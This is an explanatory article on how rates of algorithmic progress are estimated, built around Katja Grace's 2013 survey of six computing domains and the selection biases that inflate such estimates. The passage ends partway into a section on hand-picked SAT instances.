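# Measuring algorithmic progress: how rates of improvement are estimated and what selecting for economic importance does to them

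## What algorithmic progress is and how it is expressed as a yearly rate

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to do a fixed task to a fixed standard. It comes from better methods and is one of the two large parts of computing's improvement. The other is hardware progress, the rise over time in the computation that a machine, or a dollar, delivers. Researchers have measured algorithmic progress in fields as different as chess, industrial planning and the training of AI models, and they usually state it as a yearly rate. Published rates for AI models vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range from 3 to 60 times less computation per year for the same capability. Part of that spread comes from thin data, and the rest comes from choices that anyone who calculates such a rate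 has to make.

### Tasks, instances and benchmarks

An algorithm is a well-defined procedure that turns an input into an output. In *The Role of Algorithms in Computing*, the opening chapter of *Introduction to Algorithms*, Cormen and colleagues distinguish a problem from its instances. For example, the list 31, 41, 59, 26, 41, 58 is an instance of the problem of putting numbers in ascending order. A trucking company that wants the shortest round trip through its delivery stops faces a new instance of the same problem whenever the addresses change. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) call all the algorithms that solve one problem an algorithm family. Comparison sorting is one such family, with 18 algorithms in their collection.

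A benchmark is a fixed set of instances, or a fixed test with a scoring rule, on which people compare methods. Sherry and Thompson treated chess ratings and weather prediction separately from algorithms proper, because such benchmarks lack either a mathematically defined problem or a verifiably optimal answer. The same is true of much of AI. Nobody can define exactly what it means to recognize a dog in a photograph, so researchers use a test set and a required score in place of the exact problem and correct answer that sorting has. From here on, a task means a problem or a benchmark together with the standard a solution must meet.

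The task has to stay fixed because the computation can otherwise change for reasons unrelated to the method. If the trucking company grows from 20 stops to 200 and still plans its route in a minute, its records would show no progress, even though something must have improved a great deal. If it starts to accept routes 5% longer than the best one, its computer can stop earlier without any improvement in the method.

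A comparison of two algorithms must fix the size of the instance as well as the problem, because the speedup depends on size. In the textbook's example, insertion sort takes 2n² instructions to sort n numbers and merge sort takes 50n log₂ n. On the same machine, merge sort is therefore slower for a hundred numbers, about 2,000 times faster for a million, and about 17,000 times faster for ten million.

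### Separating methods from machines

In that example, Cormen and colleagues gave insertion sort a computer 100 times as fast as merge sort's, yet merge sort sorted the million numbers in about 100 seconds and insertion sort took 2,000. In practice, hardware and algorithms improve together, and an investigator who sees only the running times cannot tell how much each contributed to the speedup.

The cleanest way to measure algorithmic progress is to run old and new methods on the same machine. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) did this in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* for linear programs, which ask for the best plan under a set of linear constraints, and for mixed-integer programs, in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers. They ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on a recent desktop computer and compared the fastest solver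 from each generation on each instance. On the instances that both generations could solve within a day, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones. To measure the effect of hardware, they ran old code on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and on the new machine, which was about 20 times faster. The two factors multiply, so mixed-integer programs that both generations could solve became about 1,000 times faster to solve in twenty years.

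Even here, the gains from hardware and from better methods are not perfectly separated. In one of the tests, the hardware factor ranged from 16 to nearly 47 depending on the instance. The new solvers could also spread their work over eight processor cores, which most of the old code could not do, so some of the apparent improvement in method is the ability to use better hardware.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) on old and new computers. The SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 instances. The best result in each combination was as follows:

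| | Best solver of 1996–2003 | Best solver of 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer from 1999 | 73 solved | 106 solved |
| Computer from 2019 | 93 solved | 195 solved |

New solvers on the old computer solved 106 instances, while old solvers on the new computer solved 93, and Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. But the software's share of the total gain of 122 instances depends on which change is counted first. If the hardware is changed first, it adds 20 instances, leaving 102 for the software, or 84% of the gain. If the software is changed first, it adds 33, or 27%, leaving 89 for the hardware. This is partly because the number of instances solved within a time limit is not proportional to speed. Programmers also write for the computers available at the time, as Fichte and colleagues acknowledge.

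Often nobody has rerun the old methods, so researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by removing the hardware share from total progress. Grace did this for several areas in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), assuming that people had used the best machines of the time. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast the price of a given level of language-model performance was falling. They included only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so that shrinking profit margins would distort the trend less. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 per year.

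The weakness of this design is that any error in the other terms carries over into the remainder. In a chess example that Grace describes, David Levy and Monroe Newborn credited faster hardware with 200 rating points for each extra level of moves a program could search. By that estimate, hardware accounted for the best programs' entire rise in rating between 1978 and 1989. Software progress would have been roughly zero over those eleven years, which Grace found implausible.

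### From a factor to a yearly rate

Suppose a task takes 100 seconds with the best method of one year and 25 seconds with the best method four years later, on the same machine. People report an improvement like this in at least five ways.

| Form | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total factor | 100 ÷ 25 | 4 |
| Yearly factor | 4^(1/4) | 1.41 times per year |
| Yearly improvement | 1.41 − 1 | 41% more work per second each year |
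| Yearly saving | 1 − 1/1.41 | 29% less time each year |
| Halving time | 4 years ÷ log₂ 4 | 2 years |

Sherry and Thompson use the third form, which divides the old number of operations by the new, raises the result to the power of one over the number of years, and subtracts one. Koch and colleagues do the same when they give their factor of 50 in twenty years as 22% per year. The same progress saves 18% of the time each year and halves the time about every three and a half years. The gap between the improvement and the saving widens as progress gets faster. At 10 times per year, the improvement is 900% and the saving is 90%.

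Estimates of algorithmic progress can seem to disagree more than they do because they are expressed in different forms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates for language models. The research group Epoch AI found that the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed that progress is 4 times per year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated 3 times per year. Expressed as halving times, the three estimates are about 8, 6 and 7½ months.

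Expressing progress as a yearly rate can also create an artificial disagreement between estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares Grok 4 and GPT-5, which performed about equally well. GPT-5 came out about a month later and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement per month, compounded over twelve months, gives an implausible factor of 244 million per year. The formula assumes steady compounding, whereas Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms tend to improve in large, infrequent steps. In one family they studied, algorithms for finding the stretch of a sequence with the largest sum, three improvements followed within five years of the first algorithm in 1977, and none has come since 1982. The yearly rate for such a family depends heavily on when the measurement period ends.

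### What the unit does to the trend

So far this section has measured progress in computation or time, but many records use other units, and the shape of the curve can change with the unit. Grace gives the example of chess, where players and programs receive Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger side wins. Doubling a program's speed doubles the number of positions it can examine but adds a roughly constant number of rating points, 60 according to chess-forum lore. Looking one level further ahead takes about six times the speed.

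If a program's speed doubles every two years, after ten years it examines 32 times as many positions, searches about two levels deeper, and is rated about 300 points higher. A graph of positions examined curves steeply upward, while a graph of the rating is a straight line, rising about 30 points a year. The same progress can therefore be called accelerating or steady, depending on the measure. In practice the rating line flattens, because chess programs in tests gained less from each extra level once they had passed about 2,000 points.

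Gains in percentage points are also hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that a rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, though both are five points. The first cuts errors 500-fold, while the second cuts them by slightly less than half. This is one reason they hold performance constant and count the operations needed to reach it.

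Institutions ultimately care about dollar costs, but changes in those costs have several causes. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed to train a model to a fixed standard of image recognition had fallen tenfold in four years. In a public contest with the same target, entrants cut the cost of training from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. That larger factor also includes the effects of cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip's capacity.

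Anyone counting operations must still decide which ones to count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent gains in AI come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including some that let the model use more computing power to work out an answer. Such a technique can appear as a saving in a measure based on training compute, even when each answer takes more computing power to produce.

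The estimate can also depend on the direction of the comparison. One can ask how much more compute it would take to match a 2024 model using 2020 methods, or how much less it takes to match a 2020 model using 2024 methods. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, notes that people often treat the two answers as the same number, although they may differ. They will differ if a new method helps large models more than small ones.

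### Cheaper tasks and new tasks

Some improvements reduce the time or computation needed for a task that could already be done. Others make a task possible for the first time, and a fixed-task measure has no starting value for those. Koch and colleagues mention a linear program with 29 million variables that no solver could handle when it became public in January 2008. In April 2009 a solver finished it after 139 days, and later software on a larger machine took 16.5 hours. Software and hardware together therefore made solving it about 200 times faster after the first solution. Koch and colleagues describe the earlier step, from unsolvable to solved, as "infinite progress" because no finite speedup can be calculated for it.

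Of 240 mixed-integer instances in one standard benchmark, 149 remained unsolved by every old solver after 24 hours on the modern computer, while the new solvers took 104 seconds on average. Dividing 24 hours by 104 seconds gives 830, but that isn't a measured speedup because 24 hours is only when the experimenters stopped the old solvers. When they counted unsolved instances as if they had been solved at the time limit, the overall speedup was 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. They therefore reported a 50-fold speedup on instances that both generations could solve, and separately counted the instances that had become solvable.

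Hernandez and Brown expect the omission to be large in AI. Their series starts with AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, and so leaves out the earlier work that made AlexNet possible. They guess that scaling up an earlier game-playing method to the level of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could have taken 1,000 times the compute or more. Nobody ran that experiment, and the figure is only an illustration. Even so, measured efficiency gains clearly understate the contribution of new methods where those methods made the task feasible.

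### Why forecasters want the number

Forecasters can use the rate to estimate how soon a capability that now requires an enormous computer will require only a modest one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example with a rate of 3 times per year, in which a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute would have to tighten at the same pace. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho counts better training data along with better algorithms, since both reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and therefore calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

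For a single task, calculating the rate is mostly arithmetic once someone has fixed the size, the standard and the unit. For AI, or for computing as a whole, someone must also decide which tasks to track and how to combine their results. The method of combining can greatly change the rate. Suppose two tasks each took 100 seconds, and one now takes one second while the other has not changed. The average of the two speedup factors is about 50. Their geometric mean, a version of which Koch and colleagues used, is 10. A firm that runs each task once a day would see its total computing time roughly halve.

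## Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six domains

In 2013 Katja Grace was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. She collected records of improvement in six areas: Boolean satisfiability, game playing, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace concluded that in these areas better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. The evidence for this figure varies widely by area, and for some areas there is almost none.

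### Past algorithms as evidence about later AI

Grace studied past progress in algorithms to learn about a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software and each improvement speeds up the next. If the most capable minds are programs, they can improve as fast as their algorithms do, so the record of existing algorithms is some evidence about that speed. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. She also wanted to know whether progress is smooth or jumpy, because large jumps from single insights could let a small group get far ahead of everyone else, while steady gains from tinkering would make that harder.

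Grace acknowledged that past rates of improvement do not carry over directly to advanced AI, because the researchers improving it may themselves be AI systems, more numerous and better funded than the people who wrote chess programs. It would be more useful for forecasting to know how much improvement a year of a skilled person's work produces, but Grace found little data on this. Even when one person owns a chess program, outsiders rarely know how many hours went into it or how many of its ideas came from other programmers. She therefore recorded mainly results, and assumed that effort in each field stays roughly stable over a few years.

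### Boolean satisfiability

Her most detailed analysis uses the SAT competition, which has run every year or two since 2002. The organizers publish how long each solver took on each instance. The competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 produced 190,074 timings on 3,015 instances. Some instances came from industry, some were made by hand, and the rest were generated at random, near the limit of what solvers could manage.

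Grace found 189 industrial and handcrafted instances that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that some solver had finished. For each one, she divided the fastest time of any solver in the later competition by the fastest time in the earlier one. A ratio of 0.5 means the instance took half as long two years later. The ratios were spread almost evenly between zero and one. The time changed by less than 1% for about 6% of the instances, and a few took two to ten times longer than before.

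Grace combined the 189 ratios into one number by imagining a bundle of work in which each instance takes up the same amount of time at the start. If T₀ is an instance's earlier time and T₁ its later time, the bundle's new running time, as a fraction of the old, is the plain average of T₁/T₀. Adding up the solving times would have given a total that depended almost entirely on the slowest instances, because starting times ranged from less than a thousandth of a second to more than a thousand seconds. For example, if one instance takes 1 second and another takes 1,000, making the first ten times faster reduces the total only from 1,001 seconds to 1,000.1.

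That average was 0.65. The square root of 0.65 is 0.81, so the bundle took 19% less time each year, which is a halving time of about three years. The harder instances improved more:

| Fastest time in the earlier competition | Instances | Average of T₁/T₀ | Time saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 20 | 0.83 | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 59 | 0.74 | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 110 | 0.58 | 24% |
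| All | 189 | 0.65 | 19% |

Grace took this pattern, in which hard instances improve faster than easy ones, as a hint that progress on any one instance of a problem slows as that instance becomes easier.

The rate also rose from 13% a year in 2007 to 2009 to 36% in 2009 to 2011. The later period had a larger share of hard instances, but the easy and middling ones also improved faster than they had in the earlier period. In 2011 the organizers switched to a newer processor, with a slightly lower clock speed and 16 times as much memory. Grace thought this change was too small to explain the difference. Only 51 of the 189 comparisons are from the later period, and only two of those are in the easiest group, so the 36% figure is based on much less data than the 13% figure.

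The weighting makes progress look slower than it was, because solving times depend partly on luck. Suppose two equally hard instances each take 50 seconds on a lucky run and 200 on an unlucky one. In the first competition, solvers are lucky with instance A and unlucky with B, and in the second the reverse happens. The total is 250 seconds both times, but the ratios of second time to first are 4 for A and 0.25 for B, which average 2.1, as if solving now took twice as long. Instances that happened to go quickly at first get too much weight, and they tend to look worse later. Luck probably also exaggerates the difference in progress between easy and hard instances, since an unlucky first run moves an instance into a harder group and a normal second run then looks like progress.

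Grace used a different method for the random instances because the organizers generate new ones each time from the same 25 or so recipes. About half the instances from a recipe have a solution and half have none, and the two kinds take very different amounts of time. The median instance can be of either kind, so Grace compared the 25th and 75th percentiles of the best times. The time fell by 12% a year at the 25th percentile and by 29% at the 75th. The recipes that had taken longest improved most at the 25th percentile, but not at the 75th. For those recipes, the average ratio of later to earlier time at the 25th percentile was 0.12 over two years, which is a reduction of 65% a year, although Grace's table gives 76%.

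Grace reports in her summary that SAT solvers improved by 5 to 15% per year, depending on the type of problem, and in her conclusion that they took around ten percent less time per year. Neither statement matches her tables well. They show 19% for industrial and handcrafted instances and 12% or 29% for random ones, and only the 12% falls within the summary's range. The mismatch is worse if the summary's range refers to gains in speed, since 19% less time is 24% more speed. Grace gives no calculation for the 5 to 15%, so her tables are a better source for a SAT rate.

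The tables leave out gains on instances that no solver had finished in the earlier competition. These gains can be large. In records collected by João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, one instance that was still unsolved after more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 was solved in 0.21 seconds in 1996. But Marques-Silva chose his instances to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware he used.

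### Chess and Go

The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Chess forums estimate that each doubling of speed adds 60 points. If speed doubles every two years, hardware contributes 30 of the 50 points a year and software the other 20. This is roughly the even split Grace reports, though she calls the estimates very noisy.

The rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association shows how easily hardware and software gains can be confused. Nearly all the progress on the list between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008. The association had just moved some programs to a new computer with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. In the same update, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place from its predecessor, so someone with only this list could have credited the whole jump to either the computer or the program.

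Grace used other rating lists to separate the effect of the new hardware from that of the new software. Two lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped when Deep Rybka 3 appeared, so part of the gain came from software. The jump on the Swedish list was about 120 points bigger, which matched the average gain for all programs on that list at the time. Grace therefore attributed about 120 points to the new computer.

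She then tried to divide up those 120 points. Each doubling of cores adds 30 to 60 points, so quadrupling them adds 60 to 120. Moving from a 32-bit to a 64-bit operating system adds about 30. That leaves at most 30 points for the doubled processor speed. Grace calls her numbers close to the forum figures, but 30 is half of the forums' 60. If processor speed doubles every two years and each doubling adds 30 points, faster processors would account for 15 of the 50 points gained each year, and software and extra cores would account for the other 35.

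A comparison on equal hardware avoids this subtraction. On one list, the best 2013 program using the same number of processors as the best 2006 program was rated 256 points higher, a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone. Almost all of that gain came in the 2008 jump, so a measurement starting in 2009 would have shown almost no improvement.

Grace also looked for signs that sharing ideas speeds up progress. Robert Houdart, who wrote the then top-rated chess program, said open-source programs had helped him greatly. But chess ratings showed no general rise after 2008 that such sharing could explain.

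Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game to even the odds. Programs gained about one stone a year over three decades, though not always steadily. In a series of prize matches against young human players, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another time did not change for three years.

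To estimate hardware's share of progress in Go, Grace used experiments in which researchers varied the computing power of the same program. In the middle of the range, a doubling added roughly 100 Elo points, which means the program beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time. The gain was smaller at the top. If computing power doubles every two years, hardware adds about 50 points a year. To compare this with progress of one stone a year, we need to know how many Elo points a stone is worth, and Grace does not give a figure. If a stone is worth 100 points, hardware explains half the progress, and if it is worth 200, a quarter. Her statement that the data are "consistent with" a half is therefore correct but weak, since they are also consistent with a smaller share.

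Go programs soon improved faster than the trend in Grace's survey. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, by four games to one. The leading programs in the survey chose moves largely by playing out many semi-random games from each position. AlphaGo added neural networks that had learned to suggest moves and judge positions. It also came from a well-funded company, whereas individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the programs Grace studied. This undercut her working assumption that effort stays about the same, which made one stone a year a less reliable forecast.

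### Factoring large numbers

Factoring a number means finding the smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. RSA encryption is secure only as long as this is too hard for very large numbers, so mathematicians keep careful records of the largest number factored. The records count only general-purpose methods, whose running time depends on the number's size and not on any special form it may have.

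The factoring record rose from about 20 digits in 1970 to 232 in 2009, and Grace gives the rate as 5.5 digits a year. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, later revised her data in *Progress in general purpose factoring*, which gives 4.5 digits a year since 1970 and about 6 between 1988 and 2009. The rates of 5.5 and 4.5 differ mostly because the periods end in different years. The 212 added digits average 5.4 a year over the 39 years to the 2009 record, but 4.5 over the 47 years to 2017, when AI Impacts wrote its revision.

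Both rates combine progress in hardware and algorithms, because people set new records partly by using more computing. Between 1990 and 2010, the amount they used grew about 10,000-fold, while AI Impacts estimates that computing per dollar grew about 100,000-fold. The records therefore show roughly what people could factor on a fixed budget.

AI Impacts suggests a way to separate them, which is to work out how much harder each extra digit makes the task and then remove the effect of added computing. For the number field sieve, the method behind the recent records, theory provides an approximate answer. The work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as

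exp[(64/9)^(1/3) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)].

This formula implies that factoring the 250-digit number RSA-250 takes 2.7 times as much work as factoring the 240-digit RSA-240. The same team factored RSA-240 in December 2019 and RSA-250 in February 2020. RSA-240 took about 900 core-years (years of work by one processor core), according to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?*, and RSA-250 took about 2,700, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). This threefold increase is close to what the formula predicts from size alone, so there is no sign of a better method, as one would expect over such a short time.

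Over a longer period, the calculation does show progress. The 232-digit record of 2009 took almost 2,000 core-years. By the formula, RSA-240 is a little more than twice as hard, so it should have taken about 4,500 core-years with the methods and processors of 2009. It took 900 in 2019, a fivefold improvement in ten years. But cores also got faster over that decade, and the records alone aren't enough to work out how much faster for this kind of work, so the split between hardware and algorithms that Grace called unclear is still unclear.

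As of December 2026, the factoring record is RSA-896, a number with 896 bits, or 270 digits. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring it with the AI model Claude on September 19, 2026. Sixteen days earlier, the engineer Eric Lu had factored the 260-digit RSA-260, the first new record since RSA-250. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *Is RSA broken?* attributes the 2026 records to faster engineering, not new mathematics. Such a gain is hard to classify because it comes from new software that makes better use of newer hardware.

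Since 2009 the factoring record has grown by 38 digits, or about 2.3 a year, less than half the earlier rate. It did not change for ten years, rose by 18 digits between December 2019 and February 2020, stayed there for six and a half years, and then rose by 20 digits in September 2026. Grace had listed factoring among the areas with fairly consistent progress. The prize contest behind many of the early records closed in 2007, so some of the slowdown may reflect less effort. The digit count can also miss improvements in method. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November 2026 Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys. This will not affect the record until someone uses the method to factor a larger number.

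### Physics simulation and operations research

For physics, Grace relied on a 2004 report for the US Department of Energy that argued for large-scale scientific simulation. A chart of magnetic fusion simulations in that report shows software contributing about as much as hardware. According to the same report, simulations of spin systems, which are simplified models of magnets, became a thousand times faster between 1970 and 1995 because of better computers, and a further ten million times faster because of better algorithms. Grace thought the report's examples had likely been selected for showing progress.

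In operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, Grace relied mainly on the solver developer Robert Bixby. He timed versions of the commercial solver CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,852 mixed-integer programs from real applications, apparently on a single machine. Speed roughly doubled every year, though some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others. Koch and colleagues later measured a much slower improvement of 22% a year on instances that both 2001 and 2020 solvers could solve.

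Progress on linear programs was less steady. Bixby cites a 3,300-fold speedup from algorithms at some point before 2004, compared with 1,600-fold from hardware, and then little further improvement from algorithms up to 2011. A forecast that extended the earlier trend from 2004 would have been far too high.

### Machine learning

Grace found "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy" in machine learning. Programs that analyze the grammar of sentences reached about 90% accuracy in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. The speech researcher Roger Moore thought error rates in transcribing conversation were levelling off somewhere between 20 and 50%. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, described a common pattern in which a trivial method does fairly well, moderate work brings a clear improvement, and after that even great effort achieves little. He expected most vision and language software to level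 off well below human ability.

Part of this slowdown comes from the unit of measurement, as Grace warned. The grammar programs gained only about three percentage points in 16 years, but their errors fell by about a third.

Her report already contained evidence of a break in the pattern. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in a 2013 email that Geoffrey Hinton's team had won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest with 15% error, when everyone else had about 25%. The winning program was AlexNet, which Hernandez and Brown later used as the starting point for their measurements. LeCun saw little new in the basic method and attributed the success to "a ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs", a large dataset, and eight months of trying out tricks and settings. If he was right, one of the largest jumps in the survey came more from hardware, data and engineering than from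 a new algorithm, although Grace had no figures to show how much each contributed.

The plateau Davis described was a poor guide to the following decade. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) noted that observers generally saw faster progress in machine learning than Grace's data had shown. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) found that many measures of the field, including benchmarks, had grown exponentially at roughly constant rates over long periods. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the length of the coding, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. These trends include the effects of much larger computers and budgets, so they do not show that algorithms alone sped up.

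### Comparing algorithms with hardware

Grace does not calculate the headline range of 50 to 100% step by step, but readers can check it against her figures. Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, so they should be compared by counting doublings. If hardware makes a task 4 times faster and algorithms make it 16 times faster, hardware contributed two doublings and algorithms contributed four, or 200% as much.

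The table applies this to each area with usable numbers. The figures for SAT, chess and mixed-integer programming are based on the assumption that hardware speed doubles every two years. The figures for production planning come from a passage that the economist Robin Hanson, who had seen a draft of Grace's report, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias.

| Area | From algorithms | From hardware | Algorithms as a share of hardware |
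|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, industrial and handcrafted | 1.24 times per year | 1.41 times per year | 62% |
| Chess | 20 Elo points per year | 30 Elo points per year | 67% |
| Fusion simulation | about equal | about equal | about 100% |
| Linear programming, before 2004 | 3,300 times | 1,600 times | 110% |
| Production planning, over 15 years | 43,000 times | 1,000 times | 154% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2 times per year | 1.41 times per year | 200% |
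| Spin systems, 1970–1995 | 10 million times | 1,000 times | 233% |

SAT and chess fall inside Grace's range, and fusion simulation is at its upper edge. Linear programming is slightly above the range, and the last three are far above it. Grace may have discounted those three because people had drawn attention to them for their fast progress. The survey does not contain enough information to calculate a share for Go, factoring or machine learning.

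Which areas fall inside the range depends heavily on the assumed speed of hardware progress. In its factoring study, AI Impacts estimated that computing per dollar grew tenfold every four years, doubling about every 14 months. At that rate, the SAT figure drops to 37%. In chess, at 60 points per doubling, hardware would account for all 50 points a year. The SAT result also depends on using Grace's tables. With the 5 to 15% a year from her summary, algorithms would have contributed only 14 to 40% as much as hardware, even with the slower hardware trend. AI Impacts repeated the 50 to 100% range in 2017 "with low confidence", which seems right. The range is a fair rough description of a few areas, but the data do not establish either end of it.

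Hanson took the similarity between the two rates as real and asked what could cause it. Large companies develop hardware through costly, coordinated research, whereas many small groups develop algorithms by watching and copying one another, so there is no obvious reason for the two to improve at similar rates. His preferred explanation was that hardware progress also drives algorithmic progress. Faster machines let researchers try more ideas. They also make some known methods worthwhile for the first time, because methods with high fixed overhead, such as merge sort, are worth using only on large problems. If this is right, subtracting the hardware share from total progress understates hardware's contribution, since some of the remainder would not have happened without faster machines. Hanson also predicted that when hardware progress slows, algorithmic progress will slow by a comparable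 amount.

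## How the choice of problems biases the estimate

In Grace's survey, the areas with the fastest measured progress were mostly ones that people had already held up as examples of fast progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes, in a review of earlier studies, that some areas of computing stagnate while others improve rapidly. An estimate therefore depends on which tasks someone chose to measure. If those tasks are not typical of the ones the estimate should describe, the resulting distortion is a selection effect.

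### How a sample can mislead

Algorithms often become famous because they brought a large speedup, so the examples that come to mind first tend to show fast progress. People arguing for research funding strengthen this effect by choosing impressive examples. Grace notes that a problem can also become well known because every attempt to solve it has failed, which would bias an estimate downward.

Researchers also choose tasks they can get data for. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* offered a prize for new tests of old chess programs. The post describes chess as not the most relevant area for future AI, but as having an unusually long history and unusually clear measures of performance. Researchers can test only the old programs they can still run. Fichte and colleagues could not get BerkMin, a successful SAT solver of the early 2000s, to run on a current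 operating system. If the programs that can still be run are weaker than the best of their time, a comparison with them exaggerates progress.

Developers of integer-programming solvers have tuned them heavily on MIPLIB, the standard public collection of mixed-integer programs. Koch and colleagues say this tuning clearly helps the newer solvers and may lead to an overestimate of progress. Vendors have a reason to tune because high rankings on public benchmarks improve their reputations. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* uses such rankings to show how quickly new solvers from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei have risen.

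Grace considered whether tuning had inflated her SAT results. The competition publishes its instances, so developers could prepare for any that were reused, but not for the random ones. She reported that performance had improved more on the random instances than on the repeated ones, and concluded that tuning probably did not have a big effect. Her tables only partly support this, since performance on the random instances improved faster at the 75th percentile but more slowly at the 25th.

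Qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measurements as targets. Grace's example is speech recognition, where accuracy in fixed conditions is fairly easy to measure. It is much harder to measure the range of conditions in which a program works well, weighted by how often people want to use it in each. She therefore expected well-defined measures to overstate the progress people care about.

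Collections of test instances are also biased. People seldom add an instance that a solver handled quickly on the first try, so collections lean toward hard instances, where solvers tend to improve most. But Koch and colleagues point out that users also write models with current solvers in mind. Collections therefore contain too few models that are still impractical, including some that later solvers will make easy.

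### Grace's rules for choosing evidence

Grace's main rule was to prefer assessments planned before the results were known. She trusted competitions more than retrospective analyses, and problems chosen early more than those chosen after some progress. She also advised considering authors' motives and treating many estimates as optimistic rather than representative.

Suppose 10 of 100 problems become a thousand times faster to solve over a decade and the other 90 do not change. Someone who lists all 100 at the start will find a geometric mean speedup of about 2, while someone who looks for examples at the end will probably pick from the 10 and report a speedup of 1,000.

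The 2003 edition of MIPLIB shows the value of listing problems early. Five of its instances were still unsolved when Koch and colleagues ran their tests, despite substantial effort by researchers. A list drawn up in 2020 to illustrate progress would be very unlikely to include those five.

Competitions also involve selection. Grace worried that organizers might reuse instances they expected to stay suitably difficult, which would leave out those about to become easy and make progress look slower than it was. She still thought optimistic samples were useful for showing how fast progress can be at the high end, as long as nobody mistakes them for the average.

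### The 43,000-fold speedup

The most quoted figure for algorithmic progress comes from *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's science advisers on federal funding for computing research. Under the heading "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", the advisers gave an example from the optimization expert Martin Grötschel. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and linear-programming algorithms of 1988 could be solved in about a minute in 2003.

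Since 82 years is about 43 million minutes, the model had become 43 million times faster to solve. The advisers attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and the remaining factor of 43,000 to better algorithms. Over 15 years, that is an improvement of 2.04 times per year for algorithms and 1.58 times per year for processors.

The 82-year starting point is itself an estimate, since nobody ran the computation for that long. The larger problem is that the example may have been selected for its result. The advisers called it "just one example", and Grace thought it very likely that someone had chosen it to show a large speedup. The advisers were also recommending more federal money for research of this kind. They said they turned to numerical algorithms because progress in speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics was as much about quality as speed, which made it hard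 to quantify.

Speedups in optimization vary so much that no single problem can represent the field, and an estimate based on one depends heavily on which one is chosen. Koch and colleagues list nine integer programs that they solved with old software on a Pentium III and with new software on a modern desktop computer. One of them, nw04, became 33 times faster to solve, while another, neos1171737, became 43,725 times faster. The median speedup was 209-fold. These figures include a hardware gain of about 20-fold, which explains little of the spread.

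Broader tests of linear programming also showed a smaller gain than Grötschel's production-planning model. Robert Bixby, the solver developer whose results Grace used, concluded from studies covering 1987 to 2001 that algorithms had become about a thousand times faster, which is about one fortieth of the gain on Grötschel's model over a similar period.

The Atlantic Council's *A World Run on Algorithms* (2013) dropped the qualification and described the 43,000-fold gain on one model as an improvement in "algorithm performance". A reader could easily take that to mean algorithms in general.

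### Hand-picked SAT instances

João Marques-Silva's SAT records show the effect of choosing instances after they have become easy. The table gives solving times in seconds for four of his seven instances.

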